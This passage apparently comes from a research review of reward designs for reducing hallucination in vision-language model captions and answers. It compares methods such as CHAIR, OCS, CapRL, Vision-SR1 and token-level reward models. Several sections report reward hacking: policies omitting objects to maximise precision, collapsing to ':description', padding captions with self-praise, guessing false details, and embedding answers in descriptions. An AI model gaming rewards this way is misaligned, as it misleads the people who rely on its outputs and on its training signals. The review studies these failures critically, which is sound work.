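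The lower POPE score, on the other hand, reflects more missed objects, not more invented ones. Fact-RLHF reduced the share of "yes" answers from 47.1% to 41.8%, while average accuracy over POPE's three sets of questions only fell from 83.1% to 82.9%. POPE asks about present and absent objects equally often, so these figures imply that the model wrongly said "yes" about 9% of absent objects instead of 14%, and missed 25% of present objects instead of 20%. Most of the change is that the model says "no" more often, which a blind reward could also have produced.

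It's also unclear how much the captions contributed, because Fact-RLHF changed other parts of the reward at the same time. Correct answers to multiple-choice and yes/no questions earned two extra points. Incomplete answers lost eight points. Every answer also received a length term, which was its number of tokens divided by 896 and multiplied by −10 for general questions, −40 for detailed descriptions and +2.5 for complex reasoning.

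For a detailed description, 100 additional tokens therefore lower the reward by about 4.5 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that scores 4.5 points higher than another has a 99% probability of being preferred. Since Sun and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary RLHF to longer answers, the length term alone could account for much of the improvement. Their published comparisons never add the captions and these other terms separately.

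In a smaller experiment, Sun and colleagues used the caption-informed reward model without reinforcement learning. They used it to filter out 30%, 50% or 70% of the original training conversations, then fine-tuned a model on the rest. The LLaVA-Bench score rose slightly, from 81.0 to between 81.2 and 81.8, and the MMHal-Bench and POPE scores hardly changed. They suggest that the reward model may have been too weak, or that a model can't learn to avoid hallucinations from better examples alone and needs to be penalized for its own. The experiment provides no independent evidence that captions help in reinforcement learning, though it doesn't rule this out.

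### CHAIR as a reward

A complete object list avoids much of the trouble with claims that the reference doesn't mention. Images in the COCO collection are labeled for 80 object categories, so an image without a "dog" label usually contains no dog. These labels still need care, because COCO has a category for dining tables but not for coffee tables. Rohrbach and colleagues found that CHAIR counted too many hallucinations with either the labels or the human captions alone, so they combined the two.

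Nguyen and colleagues turned this measure into a reward for InstructBLIP, a VLM whose detailed captions contained many hallucinations. They left the model's weights unchanged and used PPO to train 20 artificial prompt tokens that precede the instruction. The simplest reward is one minus CHAIR_i, or object precision. Naming another object raises the expected reward only if the probability that the object is present is higher than the caption's current precision. Suppose the model is 99% sure of one object, 90% sure of a second and 70% sure of a third. Expected precision is 99% if it names only the first, 94.5% if it names the first two and 86% if it names all three, so the model does best by naming only the first.

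Nguyen and colleagues' alternative, the Object Consistency Score (OCS), is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, also known as the F1 score. If a caption names *m* objects, *t* of them correctly, and the image contains *n*, then

$$\mathrm{OCS} = \frac{2t}{m+n}$$

If a caption names one more object, which is present with probability *p*, the expected score becomes 2(*t* + *p*)/(*m* + *n* + 1). This is higher than the current score when *p* exceeds *t*/(*m* + *n*), which is half the current score. A caption with an OCS of 0.8 therefore gains from naming any additional object that is more than 40% likely to be present. The coverage term removes the incentive to stop early, but it also rewards some guesses that are more likely wrong than right. The common variant of F1 that treats precision as twice as important as coverage would raise the threshold in this case to 64%.

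The results on COCO show both the exploit and the repair:

| Reward | Precision of objects | Coverage of objects | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% |
| 1 − CHAIR_i | 93.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| OCS | 93.2% | 70.2% | 17.8% |

With the CHAIR reward, the model stopped mentioning most of the objects it had previously named correctly, while OCS gave almost the same precision and preserved nearly all of the model's coverage. The model trained with OCS remained cautious despite the low threshold for guessing, perhaps because training could change only the prompt tokens and a KL penalty kept it close to the original model. Its captions shrank from an average of 110 tokens to 81, but its coverage shows that it did not achieve its precision by leaving out listed objects.

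The same training also reduced the share of LLaVA's captions with a hallucinated object from 62.7% to 22.2%. On Visual Genome, a dataset with more annotated objects per image, it reduced InstructBLIP's share from 72% to 43%, as measured by a broader version of CHAIR that uses a language model to extract the objects. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences are uncertain, but the large reductions are unlikely to be due to chance.

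These results are the best evidence in this group that a reward computed without the image can reduce hallucination, but they cover only the object categories in the lists. On COCO, the reward and the test use the same 80 categories, so a hallucinated fence, which is not among them, affects neither. Attributes and relations also go unchecked. The trained model described one photograph as showing zebras "standing on top of each other", and it would have received the same reward for saying they were standing apart. Nguyen and colleagues propose extending OCS to pairs such as "dog, brown" and triplets such as "dog, under, umbrella". That would require annotations complete enough for a missing triplet to count as evidence that the claim is false, and a scene has far more relations than objects.

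### When nobody has described the image

A reward based on captions or object labels needs them for every training image, but object detectors can supply labels for new images. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the COCO experiment with object lists from two versions of YOLO, a family of detectors, keeping only detections with confidence above 0.7. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell to 25.5% with the older version and 22.3% with the newer one, compared with 17.8% with human annotations. Detector errors carry over into the reward, so the policy can lose points for correctly mentioning an object that the detector missed.

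Descriptions of other images can serve as a rougher substitute. *Re3Cap* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) searches a captioned collection for the three images most similar to the one in question and keeps the sentences whose content recurs in their descriptions. It then searches again with the policy's own caption as the query. Content that recurs only in the second set of results counts as a possible hallucination, and content that recurs only in the first as a possible omission.

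This method has a weakness with unusual images. If a photograph shows a dog under a beach umbrella but no water, most similar photographs probably do show the sea, so the comparison could wrongly list water as an omission. Jia and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the comparison to the policy as advice instead of using it as a reward. The policy rewrites its caption with the image still available, and a separate reward scores the new version. The policy can therefore reject advice that the image contradicts, provided it checks the image. They report an average improvement of 8.64% over ordinary GRPO in describing relations between objects on COCO-LN500, a set of 500 captioned images.

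## Rewards from a language model that answers questions from a caption

A question-answering reward needs no rule for scoring claims that a reference text leaves out. If a question asks what colour the dog is, giving the right colour raises the caption's score, and claims unrelated to any of the questions don't affect it. Nobody has to write a reference caption, and the policy can use any wording that lets a reader work out the answers.

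### From a caption to a score

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, start from the idea that a good caption should let someone who can't see the image answer questions about it. They train a 3-billion-parameter VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with GRPO. The policy receives an image and an instruction to describe it, and writes a group of captions. A separate language model of similar size then receives each caption along with multiple-choice questions about the image, but not the image itself. The reward is the share of questions it answers correctly:

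$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[M(c,\ \mathrm{shuffle}(q_k)) = a_k\big]$$

Here *c* is the caption, *M* is the language model, *q_k* is a question drawn at random from those written for the image, and *a_k* is its correct answer. Each term in the sum is 1 if *M* answers correctly and 0 otherwise.

The program shuffles the options each time it gives the language model a question, because language models tend to favour certain positions, such as the first option, when they don't know the answer. Without shuffling, a caption with no useful information would score well if the correct answer happened to be in the favoured position.

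Asking several times also makes the score less noisy. Models trained with one answer per caption averaged 47.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 48.4 for four answers and 48.3 for eight. Even with eight independent answers, the standard error of a caption's score is about 0.16 if the language model answers correctly from that caption 70% of the time.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger VLM, wrote five questions for each image. Some could be answered from common knowledge, so they were a poor test of the caption. To remove them, Xing and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-3B answer each question four times with the image and four times without it. They kept the questions that it usually got right with the image and wrong without it, which left about 75,000 images. Training on the rejected questions instead lowered the average score by 1.1 points. They suggest that the drop was small because their filter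 was strict, so many rejected questions revealed very little about their answers.

Training starts from the same model that filtered the questions, so the surviving questions mostly concern things the model can already recognise. The reward thus encourages the policy to write down more of what it recognises, not to perceive images more accurately. The filter also keeps a wrong reference answer if both models misread the image in the same way, and the reward then favours the false claim.

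### The results, and the case against judges that see the image

Xing and colleagues compared their reward with two alternatives in which a VLM receives the image and rates the whole caption. The VLM was UnifiedReward, a reward model for images and text, in one case and Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself in the other. The scores below are averages over eleven benchmarks, on which a language model answers the questions from the captions alone.

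| Model writing the captions | Reward in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Rating by UnifiedReward | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Rating by Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Question answering (CapRL) | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | None | 48.3 |

The small model matched one 24 times its size on the Prism evaluation. But Prism uses the same procedure as the reward, so it favours a model trained on that reward.

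In a fairer test, Xing and colleagues used their trained model to write new captions for the images in two existing datasets of about a million images each, then trained other VLMs on the old or new captions. The new captions raised the average score over twelve benchmarks from 56.7 to 58.7 for one dataset and from 57.1 to 59.9 for the other. The captions are evidently informative, but neither evaluation counts false claims.

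Both judges were open to reward hacking, in opposite directions. Under UnifiedReward, the captions became shorter until the policy wrote only ":description". Xing and colleagues attribute this to the judge's training data, which included many short captions from text-to-image datasets. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave long captions higher rewards, and the policy learned to write long passages unrelated to the image, including repeated claims that the caption was high quality. Xing and colleagues conclude that rewards from such judges are "fundamentally unreliable".

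That conclusion is broader than the evidence supports. Both judges were small and gave each caption a single overall rating, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger judges or judges that check one claim at a time. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which extends the method to video, reports results more favourable to judges. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 41.2 before training, 44.7 after training with a VLM as judge and 47.5 after training with question answering. Training with the judge therefore achieved more than half the gain of training with question answering, even though the evaluation again favoured question answering.

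A model can also hack a question-answering reward by writing longer captions, since each additional detail might answer another question. Yang and colleagues observed that captions kept growing during training, until more than 30% hit the length limit and were cut off. Yang and colleagues therefore added a length reward, which is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls linearly to 0 at 3,072. This stabilized the length, and the shorter captions did about as well on video benchmarks. They also kept eight draws per caption. On video, going from one draw to two raised the average from 43.9 to 45.7, and further draws made little difference.

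The length reward keeps captions from growing without limit, but 2,048 tokens is still very long. Before Nguyen and colleagues trained InstructBLIP, its captions averaged 110 tokens. A caption several times that length can contain many false claims without losing any of its length reward.

### Claims that nobody asks about

Suppose there are ten questions about an image, each with four options. Caption A makes six true claims, which answer six of the questions. Caption B makes eight true claims, which answer eight of the questions, and six false claims unrelated to any question. The language model guesses at random when the caption doesn't give the answer.

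| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 6 | 8 |
| False claims | 0 | 6 |
| Questions answered from the caption | 6 | 8 |
| Correct guesses expected on the rest | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected reward | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 100% | 57% |

Caption B receives a higher reward than caption A, although nearly half of its claims are false. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of B against A by about 4.5.

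The six false claims didn't affect B's score, since a caption with the same eight true claims and no false ones would also score 0.85. The reward pushes the policy towards false claims because the policy can raise its expected score by guessing. If the caption leaves a four-option question open, the language model has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. If the policy instead writes a claim that answers the question, and the claim is true with probability *p*, the expected score on that question is about *p*. A guess by the policy therefore raises the expected score whenever it is more than 25% likely to be true.

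Nguyen and colleagues' object score also rewarded some unlikely guesses, but it covered every object on the list. Here the threshold applies only to claims that a question asks about, and other guesses carry no penalty. A policy that assigns a 30% probability to the dog being a terrier should therefore call it a terrier, in case a question asks about the breed. Writing "possibly a terrier" doesn't increase the reward, because the language model will probably choose the same option either way.

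The policy writes each caption without seeing the questions, so if some questions are about colours, training encourages it to get colours right in every image. This may be why so few questions per image are enough. When Xing and colleagues trained on 20,000 images, the average score rose from 40.6 to 48.0 with one question per image and to 48.5 with three.

But this pressure applies only to the kinds of facts that the questions tend to cover. A model that writes questions while looking at a beach photograph will mostly write about the dog, the umbrella and the people. To include a question about whether there is water, it would have to predict that a caption might get this wrong. More questions help catch omissions, because an image has limited visible contents, but they help less with invented details, because a caption could contain any number of them.

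### Did hallucination increase?

Yang and colleagues report one direct test on images, using HAT, a benchmark for hallucination in captions. They used measures from earlier work to score captions for coverage and for factuality, which is roughly the share of a caption's claims that are correct. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's factuality rose slightly, from 79.3 to 80.5, and its coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7. The 72-billion-parameter model, without this training, had higher factuality, at 83.8, but lower coverage, at 69.7.

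So precision held up while the captions became much fuller, but each caption may still contain more errors. If the number of true claims grew in proportion to coverage, the number of false claims rose by about 15%, even though their share fell.

The results on video are worse. Yang and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-4B and had a language model compare its captions with reference captions:

| Test | Coverage before | Coverage after | Precision before | Precision after |
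|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that precision fell because longer captions include true details that the references don't mention, and also contain more small errors and occasional hallucinations. The comparison can't fully separate these two causes, for the same reason that a caption-based reward can't. But precision still fell by seven points on Dream-1K, even though Yang and colleagues had a stronger model write denser references and relaxed the matching so that plausible extra details would not count as errors. Higher coverage doesn't have to bring this loss of precision, since an untrained model of the same family with 235 billion parameters covered 39.5% of Dream-1K's reference details at a precision of 89.5%.

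In Tang and colleagues' training plot, correctness fell while the reward kept rising. They designed CCCaption to fix this weakness with better questions and a second reward.

Four different VLMs write the questions, and a program discards those that add least to the variety of the set. The resulting set has 44,000 training images with about ten questions each. Training concentrates on questions that can be answered from some captions in a group but not others, because a question that can be answered from every caption provides no learning signal for GRPO. The average score on four question-answering benchmarks was 43.3 before training, 44.1 after training with CapRL-style questions, and 45.9 after training with the new questions.

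The second reward is the correctness reward described earlier, in which a judge model checks the caption's claims against the image. The total is

$$R = \alpha\,R_{\text{completeness}} + (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{correctness}}$$

Completeness is the share of questions answered, and correctness is the average score of the claims. Tang and colleagues set α to 0.05, so correctness has 95% of the weight. They explain that they did this because hallucinations are sparse. Presumably, most captions therefore differ little in correctness, and completeness would dominate if correctness had a small weight.

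If the judge is always right, caption A in the example now scores 0.985 and caption B about 0.59. B would score higher only if completeness had more than 74% of the weight.

The judge scores at most five claims per caption. If a caption makes 50 claims, three of them false, and the judge checks a random five, it misses all three about 72% of the time. The judge is also the same model that training starts from, Qwen3-VL-2B, so it may well make the same mistakes as the policy, such as taking a rope for a snake.

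Tang and colleagues then measured correctness on images from nine datasets, again by splitting captions into claims. They also ran 600 pairwise comparisons, in which a larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B, chose between a model's caption and one from a fixed set of competitors. The pairwise score is the number of wins minus the number of losses, normalized.

| Trained model | Starting model | Correctness before | Correctness after | Pairwise score before | Pairwise score after |
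|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapRL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 67.77 | 66.91 | −6.89 | 17.56 |
| CCCaption-2B | Qwen3-VL-2B | 70.19 | 70.57 | 41.39 | 46.39 |

CapRL-3B's correctness fell by 0.86 points, and CCCaption-2B's rose by 0.38. Tang and colleagues call CapRL-3B's drop a significant increase in hallucination, but the table has no error bars, and the two starting models differ by 2.4 points. CapRL-3B's correctness fell on seven of the nine datasets, by up to 3.2 points, and rose by 2.1 on charts. Charts also account for more than half of CCCaption-2B's average gain.

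The measure depends on a model as judge. On AI2D, a set of school science diagrams, every captioning model scored between 48 and 53, whether it had 2 billion parameters or 38 billion. That would be odd if the score mainly reflected caption quality, and it suggests that the judge has trouble verifying claims about diagrams. But the average scores of all seven models lie within 3.7 points of each other, so a fall of 0.86 is not negligible.

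It also conflicts with the result on HAT, where training raised factuality by 1.2 points. The model in that test has exactly the same scores as CapRL-3B on the eleven question-answering benchmarks, so it is probably the same model. Tang and colleagues also took their measure from the same earlier work as Yang and colleagues. The two tests differed in their images and possibly their judge, which was enough to reverse the sign of the effect.

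By comparison, CapRL-3B's gain in the pairwise comparisons is large. If the score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, and there are no ties, 24 points correspond to winning 59% of comparisons instead of 47%. CapRL-3B could gain this much while hallucinating slightly more, because pairwise comparisons reward coverage as well as accuracy, and a caption with many more true details and a few more false ones may win. The judge may also favour long captions for their length alone. Qwen3-VL-2B scored far higher than the 38-billion-parameter InternVL3.5, at 19.19, so the judge may also favour its own model family, though that can't explain why CapRL-3B improved on the model it was trained from.

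The comparison between CapRL-3B and CCCaption-2B mixes the effects of different rewards, questions and starting models. Tang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-2B with each reward separately, which is a cleaner test:

| Reward | Charts: questions answered | Charts: correctness | OCRBench: questions answered | OCRBench: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.00 | 64.53 | 50.16 | 82.32 |
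| Completeness only | 74.56 | 65.84 | 47.90 | 81.93 |
| Correctness only | 71.60 | 68.11 | 40.45 | 83.55 |
| Both | 75.12 | 66.72 | 55.34 | 83.09 |

OCRBench tests how well models read text in images. With the completeness reward alone, correctness rose by 1.3 points on charts and fell by 0.4 on OCRBench, so this experiment doesn't show that the question-answering reward reliably increases hallucination. Adding the correctness reward raised correctness by about a point on both. With the correctness reward alone, the captions were the most accurate, but the share of OCRBench questions answerable from them was ten points lower, as expected from a reward that never penalizes omissions.

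On images, question-answering rewards seem to increase coverage a great deal and leave precision roughly unchanged. They are therefore good for producing fuller captions, but they haven't been shown to remove hallucinations.

### Answering from one's own description

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, use a similar reward to train models that answer questions about images. The policy receives the image and the question, and writes a description, some reasoning and an answer. The same model then receives the question and the description without the image, and answers again. The description earns a reward if this second answer is correct:

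$$r_{\text{visual}} = \mathbb{1}\big[f(c,q) = a^*\big]$$

Here *c* is the description, *q* the question, *f* the model and *a\** the reference answer. The first answer gets its own reward. Li and colleagues calculate the advantages for the two rewards separately, so a good description followed by a bad answer still gets credit. The method doesn't need a second model, and on a 7-billion-parameter model the extra pass increased training time from about 10.5 hours to 13.

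They trained three VLMs on 47,000 questions and tested them on HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions designed to expose hallucinations. The fairest comparison is with training on the same questions with a reward for the final answer only:

| Starting model | Before training | Answer reward only | With description reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.1 | 67.4 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7 | 66.6 | 68.9 |
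| MiMo-VL-7B | 71.9 | 74.3 | 75.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the two Qwen models came from the answer reward. The smaller model started well below the 50% expected from guessing on yes/no questions, so much of its gain may come from learning to answer in the required format. The description reward added a small but consistent 0.9 to 2.3 points. These scores measure errors in short answers, so they provide little evidence about false claims in the descriptions themselves.

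Li and colleagues also measured how often a model answers a question correctly when Gemini-2.5-flash can't answer it from the model's description alone. They treat these cases as a sign that the model relied on language habits instead of the image. On HallusionBench, the description reward lowered this rate from 9.1% to 6.8% for the 7B Qwen model but raised it from 8.5% to 10.1% for the 3B model. Across all seven benchmarks, the simple average of the published rates fell from 9.1% to 8.4% for the 3B model and stayed at 8.7% for the 7B model. The averages printed in the paper are higher and show small improvements for both models.

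A more basic problem is that the policy is given the question before it writes the description, so it can put its answer there. Suppose the question asks for an angle that the geometry diagram doesn't label. The policy guesses 40° from the text of the problem and writes "the diagram shows an angle of 40°". The second pass then answers 40°, and if that matches the reference, the description earns full reward although the diagram has no such label. When a description states the policy's answer and the second pass repeats it, the description reward just duplicates the answer reward.

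The test for language shortcuts can't detect an invented label, because Gemini-2.5-flash doesn't receive the image either and would count the label as a sufficient description. Comparing the description with the image could detect it, as could asking a different question about the same image and seeing whether the description still helps. CapRL comes close to the second approach, since its policy writes the caption without access to the questions. The policy can still predict likely questions, but it can't simply write down the answer to a question it hasn't received.

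*SafeCap* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to requests that are dangerous only in combination with an image, such as a harmless-looking question about a photograph of a weapon. The policy writes a caption and then answers the user. A frozen language model receives the caption and the request, but not the image, and writes its own answer. A judge then decides whether the two answers agree about whether the situation is safe. If they do, the caption gets a score for how much concrete detail it contains. Otherwise, it gets none.

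The caption reward uses no reference answer. It depends only on the request and on text that models have written, so it is a blind reward in the strict sense. If a caption omits the weapon, both answers may be written as if the request were harmless, and the judge records agreement. If the caption describes a kitchen knife as a weapon, both may be refusals. Invented details can also raise the score for detail, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge measures descriptive coverage, not visual correctness. As in Vision-SR1, the policy can also write its verdict into the caption, for example by calling the scene dangerous.

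The policy's own answer receives a separate reward that favours useful answers and discounts risky ones, which probably prevents some of these failures. Ma and colleagues report that training raised average safety scores by 3.7 to 19.0 points across four models, with results on general visual tests about the same or better. They measured these gains against untrained models that also wrote a caption first. For two of the four, captioning alone had lowered the safety average by 7 to 9 points compared with answering directly, so part of their gain may only make up for that drop.

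## Reward models that take the image as input

A reward model that receives the beach photograph can compare it with any claim the policy makes about it, including claims that no caption or question covers. Its accuracy depends largely on the labels it was trained on and on how finely it scores an answer.

### From predicting words to giving scores

In a typical VLM, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small projection layer converts them into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with the text. For each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. Its last layer normally turns each hidden state into probabilities for the next token. A reward model replaces that layer with a scoring head, which outputs a single number.

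The VLM has already learned to relate words to image vectors, so a reward model built from it can start with that ability. Its builders still have to choose which hidden states to score. They can score the whole answer, each sentence or each token, and each choice needs different labels.

The choice also affects what the policy can learn. Suppose a 100-token caption scores badly because of the three words "near the water". With a single score, reinforcement learning makes all 100 tokens less likely, including the correct ones about the yellow umbrella. The correct words also appear in captions that score well, so these errors tend to cancel, but only over many samples. With a score for each token, training can lower the probability of those three words alone.

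### One score for the whole answer

In *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) built a 7-billion-parameter reward model that gives each answer one score. They kept the image encoder and projection layer fixed and trained the language model and scoring head with the Bradley-Terry loss. The training pairs covered text, images and video. Some came from public datasets. For others, the original VLM wrote several answers to a question that already had a good answer, and either GPT-4o or a program that checked the final result picked out the worse answers.

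The head scores the average of all the hidden states. If it is a single linear layer with weights *w*, the score for *T* tokens is

$$r = w^\top\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\Big) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w^\top h_t$$

where *h_t* is the hidden state of token *t*. The score is therefore an average of token scores, although the labels say nothing about any single token. Averaging also dilutes small mistakes. Over 200 tokens, one word whose own score is 10 points lower reduces the total by only 0.05, which moves the predicted preference from 50% to 51%. The real effect can be larger, because a wrong word also changes the hidden states that follow it.

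Zang and colleagues used VL-RewardBench to compare their model with VLMs from 2024 that they prompted to act as judges. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly.

| Judge | General questions | Hallucination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IXC-2.5-Reward (7B) | 84.7 | 62.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.2 (90B) | 42.6 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
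| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 |

IXC-2.5-Reward had the highest average over the three categories, but its lead came from the general questions. The prompted judges often gave ties on those questions, which a model that outputs a number almost never does. IXC-2.5-Reward did worse than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on hallucination.

IXC-2.5-Reward's 62.5% is also no better than the score of the best BaseReward model trained only on text preferences, even though IXC-2.5-Reward was trained partly on RLAIF-V, the image dataset that worked well for BaseReward. Mixing in other data can't fully explain the low score, since the final BaseReward model was also trained on a mixture and did well. The two projects started from different VLMs, which may account for much of the gap. Receiving images and training on image preferences did not make IXC-2.5-Reward good at judging hallucination.

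Zang and colleagues then used the model as the reward for PPO. The policy's score on WildVision, a test of open conversation about images, rose from 37.5 to 74.6. Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading text in images rose or fell by about three points or less. The reward improved conversation, but none of the 13 benchmarks measures hallucination, so it is unclear whether the answers became more truthful.

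Part of the conversational gain could have come from longer answers. To stop the reward model from learning that longer is better, Zang and colleagues removed training pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the other. Without this filter, the policy's answers grew from an average of 274 tokens to 361, and its WildVision score rose further, to 76.2. They attribute the extra points to judge models' bias toward long answers, and kept the filter despite the lower scores. Best-of-4 sampling raised the WildVision score to 77.7 while adding only nine tokens per answer, so length probably explains little of that gain.

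Some evidence suggests that the score depends on the image. Zang and colleagues found hallucinated answers and questions that belonged to a different picture among the low-scoring training examples. A reward model must make some use of the image to detect a mismatched picture, but it could do that and still miss a smaller error, such as a wrong colour.

### Labels for sentences and segments

Preference pairs don't identify which part of an answer was wrong, so the reward model has to infer it. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had people mark the errors directly. Their dataset, M-HalDetect, contains 16,000 InstructBLIP descriptions of 4,000 COCO images. Ten annotators labelled passages as accurate, inaccurate, analysis (subjective remarks such as "the image captures the vibrancy of urban life") or unsure.

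Gunjal and colleagues trained reward models from InstructBLIP to predict these labels at the last token of each sentence or of each marked segment. With analysis counted as accurate, the sentence model was right 79% of the time and the segment model 84%. The segment model has an advantage because a false phrase doesn't share a label with the true parts of its sentence. However, it needs annotators to mark where each segment begins and ends. New captions don't have these marks, so the researchers used the sentence model for best-of-N.

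They also found that a model with only two classes gave very high scores to analysis. A policy or a best-of-N search could exploit this by choosing captions full of vague remarks, so they used a version that treats analysis as a separate class.

To score a caption, they averaged the negative logarithm of the probability that each sentence was free of hallucination, so lower scores are better. If three sentences are 95% likely to be clean and a fourth only 30%, the caption scores 0.34. Adding two more sentences at 95% improves the score to 0.24 without correcting the fourth, so this average, like precision, can be improved by padding the caption.

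People then judged the selected captions for 50 new images. The table gives the share of words that were truthful, leaving out analysis.

| Captioning model | Ordinary output | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 71% | 82% | 87% |
| LLaVA | 80.5% | 83.4% | not tested |
| mPLUG-Owl | 47.6% | 70.7% | not tested |

For InstructBLIP, the untruthful share fell from 29% to 13%, a 55% reduction. Choosing the lowest-scoring of 64 captions instead gave captions that were only 53% truthful, so the reward model separated good captions from bad ones over a wide range. It also worked on captions from two models whose outputs were not in its training data. For mPLUG-Owl, the abstract gives a 57% reduction in hallucination, but the reduction calculated from the published shares is 44%.

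This is fairly strong evidence, since the human judges could see the images. Gunjal and colleagues didn't measure coverage, but they noticed that some descriptions had become more generic and perhaps less precise, which a reward for truthful sentences would encourage.

They also trained InstructBLIP directly on the marked segments, using a form of DPO that raises the probability of accurate segments and lowers that of inaccurate ones. This increased the truthful share to 83%. When they also penalized analysis, the share was 70%, about where it had started. They suspect that InstructBLIP often ends a description with a subjective remark, so discouraging such remarks made the model keep writing after it had run out of true things to describe.

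### A label for every token

Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TLDR*, avoided both the human marking and the problem of finding segments. They started with true captions and had a language model introduce errors, such as changing "a dog chasing a ball" to "a cat chasing a ball" or swapping the colours of two objects. The instructions covered eight kinds of error, including counts, positions and text in the image. They used another prompt to check that the new caption was more than a paraphrase. They then compared the two versions and labelled the changed tokens "bad".

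The language model that wrote the errors did not receive the images, but the labels are still informative because the original captions were mostly true, so a changed detail is probably false. The captions in effect supply the facts during training, as they do for a caption-based reward. The trained reward model works without captions. It takes the image and a new answer, and applies its scoring head to every token.

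The method has two weaknesses. An edit may happen to be true, especially if it adds something the original caption left out. The errors a language model inserts may also differ from those a VLM makes by itself, and may be easier to recognise from their wording.

Fu and colleagues compared this model with one trained on the same data but with only one label per answer. The token model counts an answer as good only if every token in it is good.

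| Starting VLM | Whole answers judged correctly, one label per answer | Whole answers judged correctly, token labels |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma (3B) | 81.1% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 86.7% | 88.2% |

Token labels therefore made the verdict on the whole answer only slightly more accurate, and choosing the larger VLM helped more. Token labels are useful mainly because they locate the error. The models classified about 99% of tokens correctly, but more than 95% of tokens are good, so a program that approved everything would score above 95%. On a stricter measure, average precision in finding the bad tokens, the smaller model scored 41 out of 100 and the larger one 46. Errors in spatial relations were the hardest to judge.

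People checked the reward model on real captions from three other VLMs and found that it missed errors at sentence-level rates of 9% to 10.5%. Fu and colleagues also used its flags to help VLMs correct their own captions. Each VLM described 800 images, and the reward model flagged captions with suspected errors. The VLM then tried to correct each flagged caption, once with the suspect words marked and once without.

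| Captioning model | Captions flagged | Improved with words marked | Improved without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 25 | 12 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (90B) | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 25 | 9 | 3 |

In total, 27 captions improved when the words were marked, compared with 8 when they were not, and five became worse in each case. The numbers are small, but human judges made the comparison, and the improvement is hard to explain unless the marks often pointed to real mistakes. Marking the words also cut the average time human annotators needed to correct a caption from 111 seconds to 33.

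The evidence that this training also reduces hallucination in captions is less convincing. Training a VLM to score tokens also changes its language model, so Fu and colleagues put the original word-prediction layer back and tested the model as a captioner. With a quarter of the weight change applied, PaliGemma's rate of hallucinated tokens fell from 4.4% to 0.17%. But the reward model was used to count those tokens, and the captioner had learned from the same labels, so the two may share mistakes. Gains on independent tests were smaller. PaliGemma's accuracy at counting objects rose from 69.2% to 71.7%, and Llama's from 55% to 67.5%. With the full weight change, PaliGemma's accuracy fell to 12.5%. Fu and colleagues leave training a policy on the token scores to future work, so the benefit for reinforcement learning is still only predicted.

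### Similarity between an image and a sentence

A cheaper image-aware score needs no labels of errors at all. CLIP, a widely used pair of encoders, learned from images and their captions to give matching pairs similar vectors. The cosine of the angle between the vectors then measures how well a sentence fits an image. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, combine this similarity with the VLM's own probability for the sentence:

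$$R(s) = \lambda\,R_I(s) + (1-\lambda)\,R_T(s)$$

Here *R_I* is 100 times the cosine, or zero if the cosine is negative, and *R_T* is the product of the probabilities that the VLM gives to the tokens of sentence *s*. The VLM writes several candidates for each sentence and continues from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. At the end, the answer with the highest total becomes the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest total becomes the rejected answer. DPO trains the VLM on these pairs, and the procedure repeats. Three rounds with about 13,000 prompts took roughly 3.5 hours on a single processor for a 7-billion-parameter VLM.

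Similarity is a crude check of whether a sentence is true. The vector for a sentence summarises its overall content, so "a dog under an umbrella" and "an umbrella under a dog" can have nearly the same similarity to the photograph. A wrong number or colour may also make little difference, and a plausible but false detail can even raise the score. If the beach photographs in CLIP's training data usually had captions about the sea, adding "near the water" could make a sentence about a beach match the photograph better. Zhou and colleagues also chose a CLIP image encoder that matches the one in their VLM, so neither the similarity check nor the VLM can recover a detail that the encoder fails to represent.

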